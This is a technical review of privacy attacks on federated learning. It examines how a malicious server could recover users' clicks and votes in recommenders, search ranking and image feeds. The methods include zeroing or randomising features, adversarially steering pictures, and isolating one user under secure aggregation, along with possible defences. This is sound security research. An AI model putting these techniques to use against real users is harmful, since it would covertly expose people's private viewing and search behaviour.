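The two Steam datasets also differ. The earlier one has 3,753 users with about 31 interactions each. If it is a subset of the later one, the 8,640 users it leaves out averaged fewer than two interactions each. Yuan and colleagues found that users with fewer interactions were easier to attack, so the extra users could have changed the score considerably.

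### What the defence does

The defence in the table adds a penalty to the phone's training loss that grows as the item embeddings move away from the values the server sent. This shifts more of the learning to the user embedding, which never leaves the phone. Yuan and colleagues found that, on MovieLens, the strongest setting reduced the average squared distance that item embeddings moved over the whole of training from 0.609 to 0.0004, and increased it for user embeddings from 0.014 to 0.158.

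The defence made recommendations slightly worse. The test hid one item per user and checked whether it appeared in the top ten suggestions. It did for 36.9% of MovieLens users without the defence and 35.3% with it. For Steam users, the figure fell from 66.5% to 59.6%. A milder setting of the defence on MovieLens also reduced the attack's success to about chance, and gave slightly better recommendations than the undefended model.

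Pham and colleagues note that their search still scores higher than the shadow models under the defence. But 0.382 is only slightly above what a server would get by guessing that every film was clicked, and 0.316 is below it. An AUC would have shown whether the search still ranked clicked items above the others, which F1 at a fixed threshold can't show.

The defence weakened both attacks but does not guarantee privacy. The penalty follows a fixed rule, so a server can include it in its simulation, and without added noise even a tiny movement can carry information about a click. It is an open question whether a better search would find that information.

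### When a low leakage score comes from a weak attack

A privacy test that relies on a single search can understate how much private data an update reveals. The server searched for the clicks in the same kind of update both times, but the result rose from 0.489 to 0.979 with the second search. Anyone who had run only the first search could have concluded that federated collaborative filtering kept users' viewing private.

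*FedCRF* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a recommender that lets separate shopping platforms learn from one another's products. Each platform keeps its purchase records and uploads only embeddings of product descriptions, computed by an encoder trained partly on those records. To measure leakage, Guo and colleagues suppose that an attacker intercepts the embeddings and tries to identify who bought a certain product. The attacker finds the most similar products and predicts that their buyers also bought the target product. The attack's F1 scores range from 0.009 to 0.054, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the system protects users effectively.

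These scores are low partly because the task is hard. An average kitchen product in the data has about 14 buyers among 18,028 users, so naming 14 users at random would score roughly 0.0008. The attack scored 0.0133 on kitchen products when it used the single most similar item, more than fifteen times the chance score. But the attack requires knowing who bought the similar products, so some of its success comes from that knowledge and not from the embeddings.

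More importantly, the attack never simulates training. It uses the similarity between products, but not how their embeddings change between uploads as the platform trains on its sales. A stronger test would guess purchases that could explain those changes, as the joint search does.

That attack might well fail. Each participant here is a platform with thousands of customers, so the uploads blend many people's behaviour, and the server doesn't have the encoder's weights. FedCRF could be much safer than a system in which each phone returns its own item embeddings. The published scores don't establish this, and 0.054 and 0.983 aren't directly comparable because they come from different tasks.

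### Private item embeddings

Each user could also share less by keeping a private version of the item embeddings. Pham and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this could prevent their attack, since the server would have more unknown values to estimate than there are items.

The number of unknowns alone doesn't determine whether the clicks can be recovered, because the joint search already works with a hidden user embedding. If a phone adds a private correction z to each film's shared embedding y but still returns a gradient for the shared part, that gradient in plain collaborative filtering becomes c(p − x·(y + z))x. It still points in one direction for watched films and the opposite direction for unwatched ones, provided the predicted scores stay between 0 and 1. With four unwatched films for every watched one, the smaller group is almost certainly the watched films. Private embeddings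 would protect the clicks better if the phone returned no separate gradient for each film.

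## Search ranking: features set to zero or replaced with random numbers

A search-ranking model scores every result with the same weights, whereas a film recommender returns a separate list of numbers for each film. A phone that has trained on several pages of search results sends back one set of changes that combines all the clicks. In the published experiments, feature manipulation makes the biggest difference for search ranking. On data from Microsoft's Bing search engine, Pham and colleagues did little better than guessing when they attacked ordinary updates, but usually scored above 0.9 after replacing the features with random numbers. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the randomness and how much from the size of the numbers.

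### How a ranker learns from clicks

Learning to rank means training a model to put the most useful results first. Traditionally, human judges label how relevant each document is to a query. This is slow and expensive, and it would breach privacy if the documents were someone's emails. Online learning to rank uses clicks instead. The system shows a page of results, records the clicks and adjusts the model straight away. Clicks are an imperfect guide to relevance, because people look at the top of a page more than the bottom and can't click on results the system didn't show them.

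*Differentiable Unbiased Online Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2018) introduced pairwise differentiable gradient descent (PDGD). The model gives each candidate document a score f. PDGD then fills the page from the top by randomly drawing from the remaining documents, each with a probability proportional to e^f. Documents with high scores usually come first, but lower-scoring ones sometimes appear above them.

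After the user clicks, PDGD collects pairs of results in which she clicked one and passed over the other. This is based on the assumption that she looked at every result down to the one just below her last click. If she clicks only the second of ten results, PDGD records that she preferred it to the first and the third, and records nothing about the other seven.

For each pair, with k the clicked result and l the unclicked one, training moves the weights in the direction

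ρ · p(1 − p) · (∇f_k − ∇f_l)

Here ∇f lists how fast a result's score changes with each weight, which in a linear model is the result's features. The model's probability of drawing k before l is p, or e^(f_k) / (e^(f_k) + e^(f_l)). The product p(1 − p) is ¼ when both orders are equally likely and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The factor ρ corrects for position so that neither order counts for more in the long run. It is the probability of the same page with the two results swapped, divided by the sum of the probabilities of the original and swapped pages.

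In *Effective and Privacy-preserving Federated Online Learning to Rank*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) moved this method onto users' devices and called the result FPDGD. As *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) explains, FPDGD combines PDGD with federated averaging, the standard training round. It also adds noise for differential privacy. In tests, it ranked results significantly better than FOLtR-ES, the only other federated method available for comparison.

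Pham and colleagues found two faults in FPDGD's privacy layer. Its noise satisfies only the weaker form of differential privacy, in which users trust a central party to add the noise. FPDGD also caps the square root of the sum of the squared weights, but this type of noise requires a cap on the sum of their absolute values. The main attack experiments omit the noise, so they test only the training method.

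### Simulated users

The attack experiments use two standard datasets, which contain queries, documents, features and relevance labels but no clicks. MQ2007 has 46 features per result, including PageRank (a score based on links) and measures of how well the text matches the query. It labels relevance on a three-point scale. MSLR-WEB10K (MSLR) has 136 features per result and a five-point scale, and its labels come from a set that Bing had retired. Pham and colleagues used 1,017 training queries from MQ2007 and 6,000 from MSLR.

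A program generates the clicks from the labels. It simulates a user who reads down the page, decides at each result whether to click, and decides after each click whether to stop. In the version by Oosterhuis and de Rijke, a "navigational" user, who wants one particular page, clicks on an irrelevant result 5% of the time and on a perfect one 95% of the time, and stops after 90% of her clicks on perfect results. For an "informational" user, who browses more freely, these figures are 40%, 90% and 50%. Pham and colleagues used the same two types of user, following earlier work on federated ranking.

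With these probabilities, the informational user clicks on an average of about 3.4 results on a page of ten irrelevant ones, and the navigational user clicks on about 0.5. The navigational user clicks on nothing 60% of the time. When she doesn't click, FPDGD has no pair to learn from, so the page contributes nothing to the update.

### Writing the update in terms of the clicks

PDGD's rule for collecting pairs doesn't accept fractional clicks, so Pham and colleagues replaced it with a table of weights,

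W = I(1 − Iᵀ)

where I is the column of clicks. The entry for results k and l is I_k(1 − I_l), which is 1 if the user clicked on k but not on l, and 0 otherwise. For a page of three results with clicks on the first and third, I is (1, 0, 1) and the table is:

| | over result 1 | over result 2 | over result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result 1 preferred | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Result 2 preferred | 0 | 0 | 0 |
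| Result 3 preferred | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Fractions work the same way. If the guess is 0.9 for the first result and 0.2 for the second, the entry for preferring the first is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.72.

The whole table is zero if the user clicks on every result, because each 1 − I_l is zero, or if she clicks on none, because each I_k is zero. In both cases the query contributes nothing to the update, so the server can't tell which happened. It can reasonably assume that she clicked on nothing, since hardly anyone opens all ten results.

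In this table, PDGD also pairs every clicked result with every unclicked one, without its usual assumption about which results the user looked at. This is a legitimate way to train. *Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting* (2019) points out that the proof that PDGD is unbiased still holds if the algorithm assumes the user saw every document.

But the server has to imitate the rule that the phones follow. For a single click on the second result, the original rule produces two pairs and the table produces nine. Pham and colleagues don't say which rule their simulated phones used, though their many perfect scores suggest that the phones and the server used the same one. If the phones followed the original rule, the server could write that rule in smooth form too. The original rule counts a result as seen if there is a click anywhere below it, which equals 1 minus the product of (1 −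 I) over all the lower results.

Each entry of W multiplies two clicks together. Pham and colleagues therefore expected pairwise training to fall outside their convexity theorem, which requires the update to be a straight-line function of the clicks. Under the published formula, however, the products cancel for a single query. The factor ρ · p(1 − p) is the same whichever of the two results the user preferred, so only the net preference matters:

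I_k(1 − I_l) − I_l(1 − I_k) = I_k − I_l

In the example above, 0.72 − 0.02 is 0.70, which is the same as 0.9 − 0.2. The update from one page is therefore the sum, over all pairs, of

ρ · p(1 − p) · (I_k − I_l)(∇f_k − ∇f_l)

and this is a straight-line function of the clicks after all. The trouble starts with the second query. By then the phone has already changed the weights in response to the first page's clicks, so p depends on those clicks as well.

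The formula also contains only differences between clicks on the same page, so adding 0.3 to every guess on a page would leave the simulated update unchanged. An AUC can be perfect despite this ambiguity. Suppose the search leaves all ten guesses at 0.5 for a page that the user ignored. Those scores reveal nothing about the page, but they still rank below the scores of clicked results on other pages, which are near 1.

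### Giving each query its own features

In the 2023 version of the paper, Pham and colleagues manipulated the features by setting some of them to zero. They divided the features equally among a user's queries, and the results for each query kept their true values only for that query's share. With 48 features and four queries, each query's results would keep 12 features and have zeros for the other 36.

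In a linear ranker, a weight doesn't change when its feature is zero. Each page of results therefore changes only its own block of weights, and its scores depend only on that block, which no other page has changed. Even if the phone trains on sixteen pages in a row, each page produces the same update as it would alone, so earlier queries no longer complicate the updates from the second query onward.

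This benefit is only partial for a neural network. Each first-layer weight connects directly to a feature, so it belongs to one query. But all the queries share the weights in later layers, and those weights influence how much the first layer changes.

Pham and colleagues tested the attack on MSLR, with up to 16 queries per user and at most ten results per query. They used a linear ranker and a neural network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. With a single query, the attack reached an AUC of about 0.9 or more without manipulating the features. Its success fell as they added queries, and with eight or more, it inferred clicks from the neural network no better than guessing.

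Setting features to zero raised the AUC for the neural network from about 0.5 to between 0.6 and 0.75. For the linear ranker with 16 queries, the AUC rose to about 0.75. The paper gives the linear ranker's score without manipulation as 0.65 to 0.7 in one passage and 0.6 to 0.65 in another, so the gain was between about 0.05 and 0.15. Results also varied less from user to user.

Leaving out biases, the network has 136 × 16 + 16 × 8 + 8 = 2,312 weights, and sixteen queries involve at most 160 clicks, so a shortage of numbers in the update can't explain why reconstruction failed for the network without manipulation. Either the clicks had effects on the update that were too similar to separate, or the search couldn't find the right answer. Setting features to zero could help with both problems.

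It also uses up features quickly. With 16 queries, each gets eight or nine features, while the server has nine independent differences between clicks to find for a page of ten results. With 48 queries, each would get fewer than three features.

### Replacing every feature with noise

In the 2025 version, Pham and colleagues moved away from setting features to zero. They gave three reasons: the server has to work out which features to assign to what, anyone who checks the data will notice the zeros, and too many zeros can shrink the gradient and make it harder to match. On their conference slides, they added the problem of having more items than weights, which they said noise could "somewhat" overcome.

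In noise replacement, the server replaces all the real feature values with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. It needs those numbers to simulate the training, but it can regenerate them from a single random seed per user instead of storing them.

The server chooses the standard deviation of the noise by testing the attack on its own data with invented clicks. It tries several values and keeps the one that recovers the clicks best. Pham and colleagues did this with a grid search and chose 0.1 for the search data and 4.0 for image ranking.

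The 2025 networks have one hidden layer of 4, 8 or 16 units. The phone takes one training step per query, with a step size of 0.1 and at most ten results per query. The smallest number of queries for each dataset gives about as many results as there are features, and the larger numbers double and quadruple it. These are some of the mean AUCs for informational users, before and after the server replaced the features:

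| Dataset and queries | Linear ranker | 4 hidden units | 16 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ2007, 4 | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.78 → 1.00 | 0.75 → 1.00 |
| MQ2007, 8 | 0.76 → 0.98 | 0.66 → 0.99 | 0.60 → 1.00 |
| MQ2007, 16 | 0.66 → 0.82 | 0.57 → 0.95 | 0.53 → 1.00 |
| MSLR, 12 | 0.54 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 0.98 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| MSLR, 24 | 0.51 → 0.98 | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.50 → 0.94 |
| MSLR, 48 | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.87 | 0.50 → 0.91 |

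The gains are large in every setting, but Pham and colleagues slightly overstate them in their text. They report AUCs above 0.9 in every setting except the linear ranker with 16 queries. In their full results, which also cover navigational users and networks with 8 hidden units, 43 of the 48 AUCs with manipulated features are above 0.9. The five exceptions include the linear ranker on MSLR with 48 queries, at 0.80 and 0.86 for the two types of user, and the smallest network on MSLR with 48 queries and informational clicks, at 0.87.

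Even the 0.80 is striking, because 48 queries can involve 480 results and the linear ranker returns only 136 numbers. That is too few to solve for the clicks as unrestricted values, but the server can still rank most clicked results above most unclicked ones.

Larger networks return more weights to the server, which helps the attack when there are many clicks to recover. With 48 queries on MSLR, the network with 16 hidden units returns about 2,200 weights, and the AUC rises to 0.91. With 12 queries, the linear ranker already has enough weights, and the attack works slightly better on it than on any of the networks.

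Even the AUC of 0.96 for navigational users with 48 queries and 16 hidden units still means some mistakes. If such a user clicked on 40 of 480 results, a clicked result would on average rank below about 18 of the 440 she skipped.

Navigational clicks were usually easier to recover than informational ones. This may be because navigational users ignore more pages. Ignored pages add nothing to the update, which leaves fewer clicks to disentangle. In 2023, Pham and colleagues attributed a similar gap to the noisier behaviour of informational users, but the attack tries to recover clicks whether or not they reflect relevance, so noisy behaviour shouldn't matter in itself.

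### Comparing zeroing with noise

The 2023 and 2025 experiments use different networks and different numbers of queries, so the higher result in 2025 (0.91, against 0.75 in 2023) does not show that noise is the stronger method. The results without manipulation also differ, even where the settings seem to overlap. For the linear ranker on MSLR, the 2023 version reports click leakage at an AUC above 0.6 with 16 queries. The 2025 version reports only 0.54 or 0.55 with 12 queries, although having fewer queries should have made the attack easier.

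Pham and colleagues (2025) didn't report results for setting features to zero in search ranking, so no published test compares the two methods on the same model and queries. Replacing features with random numbers probably works better for many queries because it doesn't require dividing a fixed number of features among them, but how much better is unknown.

### Why random numbers might help

Pham and colleagues give two explanations for why noise works. One is that random features make each item unique, so its effect on the gradient is easier to see. The other is that neural networks have a great capacity to learn from random noise and can even memorise it.

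The uniqueness explanation has good mathematical support. Two random lists of 136 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, typically within about five degrees, so their effects on a linear ranker barely overlap. Real search results overlap more, and pairwise training increases the overlap because it uses only the differences between results. A feature with the same value for all ten results on a page, such as query length, therefore contributes nothing to the update. Once the features are replaced with random numbers, every feature differs from one result to the next.

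Memorisation is a weaker explanation. A linear ranker has no special capacity to memorise noise, yet its AUC on MSLR with 12 queries rises from 0.54 to 1.00, about as much as the networks' does. The networks do better with 48 queries, but their extra weights could explain that. Memorising also means fitting the labels over long training, but here the phone takes one step per query.

The size of the gradient also cannot explain any advantage that noise has over zeroing. Pham and colleagues normalised the MSLR features to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a result's feature list has a typical length of √136, or 11.7. With 12 queries, zeroing would keep about 11 of the features and reduce the length to about 3.4. Replacing the features with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces it to about 1.2. The attack still works with noise, even though noise reduces the length more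 than zeroing does.

### Randomness or scale

Replacing the MSLR features with this noise makes the values both random and a tenth as large as before. Pham and colleagues attribute the improvement to the randomness. To check this, they would have to change only one of these properties, either by dividing the real features by ten or by using noise with a standard deviation of 1.

No published run changes the scale alone. The instructions that Pham and colleagues released with their code cover the paper's experiments, and none of those listed does so. In an appendix to the 2023 version, Pham and colleagues came closer by replacing the exact zeros with noise whose standard deviation ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1. But this varied the values of the features the server wanted to switch off, not the size of those it relied on. The grid search must have compared several noise levels, but the paper reports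 only the best one.

Scale could matter a lot, because it determines how strongly one query affects the next. If a linear ranker starts with all its weights at zero and the user clicks once on a page of ten results, ρ is ½ and p(1 − p) is ¼ for every pair. For a rough estimate, we assume that the 136 features are independent with a standard deviation of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the change in the weights has a length of about 1.4, so the scores on the next page also shift by about 1.4. Differences of about 2 between two results become common, and at a difference of 2, p(1 − p) has fallen from 0.25 to 0.10.

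So the second page's contribution depends heavily on what the user clicked on the first page, the third page's depends on the clicks on both earlier pages, and the convexity theorem no longer applies.

If every feature is a tenth as large, the weights change by a tenth as much. The scores on the next page shift by that change times the page's features, which are also a tenth as large, so the shift is only 0.014. Even after a dozen queries, the shift is below 0.05 and p(1 − p) stays at almost exactly 0.25. The update is therefore almost linear in the clicks, as the theorem requires.

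This calculation applies equally to real features divided by ten, so it predicts that rescaling alone would help the server, but not by how much. Real features would still overlap, and the server might need the randomness to separate similar results. The two changes could also depend on each other, with small values making the search easy and random values ensuring it has only one answer.

L-BFGS, the optimiser used for the ranking experiments, could produce a scale effect of its own. Pham and colleagues note that it needs stopping rules that suit the size of the mismatch. In a linear ranker, shrinking the features to a tenth of their size shrinks the gradients to about a tenth and the squared mismatch to about a hundredth. If the stopping rules suited the noise better than the original features, the unmanipulated attack would look weaker than it is. The rehearsal adds to this concern because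 it tuned the manipulated features for the attack, while the baseline kept a scale chosen for training.

The unmanipulated attack's score of 0.54 on MSLR looks suspiciously low. Twelve queries give at most 120 results, fewer than the linear ranker's 136 weights, and the phone adds no noise. On MQ2007, which also has fewer results than weights (about 40 and 46), the same attack scores 0.87. The real MSLR features may overlap more. The update may also have contained the clicks but the search failed to find them, as happened with federated collaborative filtering until the server also estimated the user embedding.

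If most of the gain comes from the scale of the features, a server could make updates much more revealing with a change that appears harmless. Dividing every feature by ten, for example, keeps all the information in them and looks like a change of units. A phone could more easily detect random features, which are useless for ranking and bear no relation to the documents.

### When the server controls only some features

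A phone might calculate some features for itself, or check them against a trusted source. Pham and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with noise in only half or three quarters of the features. They tested the largest number of queries for each dataset, 16 for MQ2007 and 48 for MSLR. These are the results for informational users:

| Features replaced | MQ2007, linear | MQ2007, 16 hidden units | MSLR, linear | MSLR, 16 hidden units |
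|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| All | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Across all the models and both types of user, a server that controls half the features gets an AUC of 0.67 to 0.86 on MQ2007, but only 0.50 to 0.52 on MSLR, which is close to random guessing. With three quarters of the MSLR features, the attack on the networks still reaches only 0.51 to 0.55, so nearly all of the improvement comes from controlling the last quarter.

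The number of random features can't explain why the datasets differ, because both have about seven results per random feature. One has 23 random features (half of 46) for up to 160 results, and the other has 68 (half of 136) for up to 480.

Scale may explain this, though nobody has tested that hypothesis. On MSLR, the features outside the server's control still have a standard deviation of 1, ten times that of the noise. These features make up about 99% of the squared length of each result's feature list when the server replaces half the features, and 97% when it replaces three quarters. The real features therefore dominate both the scores and the mismatch until the server replaces the last of them.

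The estimate of how far one query shifts the next page's scores falls from 1.4 with no manipulation to 1.0 when the server controls half the features and 0.7 when it controls three quarters, then drops to 0.014 when it controls them all. This matches the sudden jump in the MSLR results. Pham and colleagues mention normalising only MSLR and don't give the spread of the MQ2007 features. If the MQ2007 values were already closer in size to the noise, each additional random feature would have more effect, which would explain the gradual rise in AUC.

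The MSLR features might instead be more redundant, so the untouched ones contribute less information. A run with the real features divided by ten would help distinguish between these explanations. If scale is responsible, controlling half the features should be much more useful on MSLR in that run than it was before.

The weak results for partial control also come from an attack designed for full control. Pham and colleagues don't report choosing a new noise level for these runs, and they tested only 48 queries, the hardest setting. A server that controls half the features might do better if it tuned the noise again, or if it gave the weights of features it can't change less influence on the mismatch. With 12 queries, its 68 random features would have to separate only 120 results.

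## Image ranking: changing pictures when the device computes the features

A server that sends a table of features can fill it with any numbers. It has less freedom when it sends pictures and each phone computes the features with a fixed vision model that all participants have agreed on, but it can still alter the pixels. Pham and colleagues tried this in a simulated picture feed where users vote pictures up or down. Altering the pixels made the votes easier to recover in most settings, though usually only slightly, because the attack already worked well on unaltered pictures.

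### Steering a picture's features

A vision model processes a picture through many layers, and the last layers produce several hundred numbers that summarise the picture's content. The ranker uses these numbers as features. The server has a copy of the vision model, so it can calculate how each pixel affects each feature and nudge the pixels until the features approach a target.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed how far this can go. They took a source picture and an unrelated guide picture, then searched for a new picture I that minimises

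‖φ(I) − φ(G)‖²

where φ gives a picture's features and G is the guide. No colour value in I could differ from the source by more than a small limit.

Changing each pixel by at most 10, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, was enough to steer the features with almost no visible distortion. On the Caffenet image classifier, the distance to the guide's features shrank to an average of 12% of the original distance. In 95 of 100 random pairs, the classifier gave the altered picture the guide's label. The features of a network with random weights were just as easy to steer, which suggests that the weakness comes from the network's structure more than its training. The method sometimes failed on handwritten characters and on a network retrained to recognise photographic styles.

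The number of pixels probably helps the server. Each picture in the federated experiment has about 150,000 colour values, while the vision models produce between 512 and 1,280 features, so the server can adjust more than a hundred values for every feature.

Sabour and colleagues altered pictures to bring their features close to those of real photographs. This would give little help to a server trying to recover votes, because the altered pictures' features would overlap as much as those of real pictures do. Pham and colleagues instead used random numbers as the target features, as in their search-ranking attack. They adjusted each picture 500 times and set no explicit limit on how much a pixel could change.

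### Splitting the target into two halves

The features of these vision models can't be negative, so Pham and colleagues drew each target from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 and replaced the negative values with zero. They then made two versions of each target, one with the first half set to zero and one with the second half, and altered a separate copy of the picture to match each version. The server sends a user one of the two copies at random.

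ResNet18, for example, has 512 features. The split sets 256 of them to zero, and replacing negative values with zero removes about 128 more, so only about 128 features need to reach particular positive values. Pham and colleagues say that the split brought the pictures much closer to their targets than a single full target did, because the task generally gets harder with more features. They don't report how close the pictures came.

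The split should also make the pictures easier to tell apart. Two lists of positive numbers always overlap somewhat, even when the numbers are random. For two long lists of this kind of noise, the cosine of the angle between them is about 1/π, or an angle of about 71 degrees. If the two pictures have zeros in opposite halves, the angle is 90 degrees, and their votes affect different weights in a linear ranker. With 512 pictures, though, about 256 share each half of the 512 weights, so the server still has only one weight per picture.

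### Results on ImageNet

The experiment used the 50,000 validation pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. Each simulated user had a 50% chance of voting for any picture. The phone trained its ranker for five passes, scoring each picture separately. The ranker was either linear or a network with 2, 4 or 8 hidden units, and users voted on one, two or four pictures per feature. Pham and colleagues ran each setting 200 times with new starting weights and votes.

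These are some of the mean AUCs. The FGSM column is for pictures altered to make the vision model misclassify them.

| Vision model and ranker | Pictures per feature | Unaltered | FGSM | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, linear | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ResNet18, linear | 4 | 0.767 | 0.766 | 0.772 |
| ResNet18, 8 hidden units | 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| ResNet18, 8 hidden units | 4 | 0.924 | 0.906 | 0.978 |
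| DenseNet121, linear | 1 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.919 |
| DenseNet121, 8 hidden units | 4 | 0.827 | 0.810 | 0.904 |
| MNasNet, 8 hidden units | 4 | 0.775 | 0.755 | 0.924 |

Steering raised the AUC by an average of 0.026 across all 48 settings. The average gain was 0.006 with one picture per feature, 0.028 with two and 0.046 with four. Nine settings had an AUC of at least 0.99 before any manipulation, so they had almost no room to improve.

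Some gains are still substantial. For ResNet18 with 8 hidden units and 2,048 pictures, the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 7.6% to 2.2%. The largest gain was on MNasNet, where the AUC rose from 0.775 to 0.924.

The linear ranker gained little, and a rough calculation suggests why. Suppose there are d features and m pictures, with m greater than d, so that many sets of votes fit the update. A simple server might choose the set that stays closest to one half for every picture. If the features are independent and interference between pictures is roughly normal, its expected AUC is

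Φ(√(2d/(m − d)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to 0.92 with two pictures per feature and 0.79 with four. Without manipulation, the three vision models other than DenseNet121 scored between 0.90 and 0.92 with two and between 0.76 and 0.77 with four. The formula depends on the number of independent features and not on their values, so replacing one independent set with another doesn't help.

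DenseNet121 scored well below these estimates, and steering made its linear results slightly worse. The pictures may have missed their targets, or the search for the votes may have stopped too early. With one picture per feature, the closed-form solution for linear models might have made the search unnecessary. The published figures are averages without standard deviations, so it is hard to tell whether a fall from 0.933 to 0.919 is meaningful.

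With one picture per feature, networks with two hidden units usually leaked less than the linear ranker, even though they return about twice as many weights. This may be because a hidden unit turns off, outputting zero, when its input is negative. If all the units are off for a picture, the vote on that picture doesn't affect the weights attached to the features. Suppose each unit independently has a 40% chance of being off for every picture in a run, and the attack is perfect unless all the units are off, in which case it does no better than chance. The average AUC would then be 0.920 with two units, 0.987 with four and nearly 1 with eight. For unaltered pictures on ResNet18, the reported averages are 0.921, 0.985 and 0.999. The 40% was fitted to the first average, but the other two predictions follow from it. Steering may help small networks by making the pictures less alike, so that a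 unit is less likely to be off for all of them.

The simulated users each voted on between 512 and 5,120 pictures in one round, and few people would vote on that many. If a user voted on fifty, the server would have far fewer unknowns than features, so it could probably recover her votes from unaltered pictures if the phone added no noise. Steering might matter more in a feed of very similar pictures, such as fifty photographs of the same breed of dog, because their natural features would overlap much more than those of ImageNet's varied pictures. Pham and colleagues didn't test such a feed.

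### Why causing misclassification didn't help

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a quick way to fool an image classifier. It works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the classifier's error, then moves every value by the same amount in the direction that does. Pham and colleagues used it to check whether any disruptive change to the pictures would help the attack. FGSM did not help in any of the 48 settings, where the AUC was either the same as for unaltered pictures or up to 0.020 lower.

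FGSM doesn't suit this attack because it is designed to make a classifier mislabel a picture, such as mistaking a dog for a cat. The server needs the dog picture's features to differ from those of every other picture the user saw. A wrong label doesn't ensure that, since the altered picture's features may overlap with the cats' as much as they used to overlap with the other dogs'.

FGSM is also limited because it takes only one step, treating the network's output as if it changed linearly with the pixels. When Sabour and colleagues used a linear approximation to steer features, the distance to the guide never fell below 80% of its original value, while their full search cut it to 50% or less in most layers. A single step might therefore steer poorly even with a suitable target.

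The size of the change probably isn't the problem. Pham and colleagues set it to 0.1. If that is on a scale from 0 to 1, FGSM moved each colour value by about 25 levels out of 255, roughly twice the typical change in the steered pictures.

### Visible changes and computing cost

Pham and colleagues measured the visible damage in two ways. Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and equals 1 for identical pictures. Its average ranged from 0.70 for ResNet18 to 0.80 for RegNet. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as pixel errors grow, averaged 25.8 decibels for ResNet18 and 29.4 for RegNet, which correspond to typical changes of about 13 and 9 levels per colour value.

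For ResNet18, the typical change was therefore larger than the maximum that Sabour and colleagues allowed for any pixel. Pham and colleagues describe the distortions as subtle but visible. A user might mistake them for poor compression, but would be more likely to notice them than a change in a hidden table of numbers. The server could penalise visible changes while altering the pictures, but Pham and colleagues expect this to weaken the attack and didn't test it.

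Altering 256 pictures for DenseNet121 took about five minutes on one Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics processor released in 2017. At that rate, altering one copy of all 50,000 pictures would take about 16 hours. The server does this only once, because it can send the same altered pictures to many users. It also has to store at least one extra file of about 147 kilobytes for each picture.

Recovering one user's votes on 4,096 pictures took another 20 seconds. This is little computation for a few targets, but the server has to repeat it for every update. A million such updates would take one processor about 230 days, so in an attack on a whole user base, recovering votes would take far longer than altering pictures.

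### Newer vision models

The four vision models in the experiment date from 2016 to 2020. Many newer systems use foundation encoders, which are large vision models that supply features for many tasks. Their features are also easy to disrupt. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked Meta's DINOv2 by changing each colour value by at most 3 levels out of 255, and its score for retrieving matching pictures fell from 84.5% to 0.5%. But this attack only pushed features away from their original values, which is easier than moving them to a chosen target.

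Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, changed pictures to match the features of chosen targets. They started with a white canvas, changed random colour values one at a time, and kept each change that brought the features closer to the target. They needed only the similarity score, not the model's weights. After 50,000 attempts per picture, the intended target was the closest of 1,000 for 94.1% of pictures on CLIP, OpenAI's encoder for images and text, and for 85.8% on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

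Current encoders can still be steered, but these results don't show that a server could hide the manipulation in an ordinary photograph. Ranking first among 1,000 targets is also easier than matching several hundred feature values. On DINOv3, the average cosine similarity to the target was only 0.54, where 1 would mean the same direction. A federated server might not need a close match, because it can compute the features each altered picture produces and mainly needs them to be distinct.

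JPEG compression easily disrupts steered features. *GapAttack* (2026) compared pictures' features before and after compression, using Meta's ImageBind encoder, and found a similarity of 0.93 for clean pictures and about 0.5 for steered ones. Pham and colleagues avoided this problem by saving their pictures as PNG files, which don't discard detail.

A phone could blur or compress each picture before extracting its features. In tests by Belousov and colleagues, blurring restored DINOv2's retrieval score to 81.6% under the simplest attack and 75.0% under one designed to survive such processing. With JPEG compression, the scores were 82.7% and only 12.8%. But if the phone always processes pictures in the same way, the server can process its own copies identically and still know the exact features. Blurring might undo the steering, but it would not stop the ordinary attack, which uses pictures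 the server hasn't altered and was already strong.

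## Secure aggregation and private retrieval: separating out one user

The attacks described so far assume that the server sees each user's update separately. With secure aggregation, it sees only the sum of many updates. A server that controls the features can still separate out one user by giving that user nonzero values for features that are zero for everyone else.

### How the masks cancel

In secure aggregation, each phone hides its update with random numbers, called masks, that cancel when the server adds the updates together. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) starts from a simple version in which every pair of phones agrees on a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

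Suppose phones A, B and C are reporting changes of 4, 7 and 2 to a single weight. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so 213 becomes 13 and −146 becomes 54. A and B share the mask 31, A and C share 58, and B and C share 90.

| Phone | Private value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +31, +58 | 93 |
| B | 7 | −31, +90 | 66 |
| C | 2 | −58, −90 | 54 |

The three numbers add up to 213, which becomes 13, the true total. The server can't learn anything about phone A's 4 from the 93 alone, because other masks could have turned any value into 93.

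For a real update, the phone scales and rounds the values to whole numbers, then adds a mask for every weight. If a phone drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so the phones give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance. The server can then collect enough pieces to remove the leftover masks. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) proves a version of this protocol secure even against a server that breaks the rules. With 1,024 phones and about a million weights, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without the masks.

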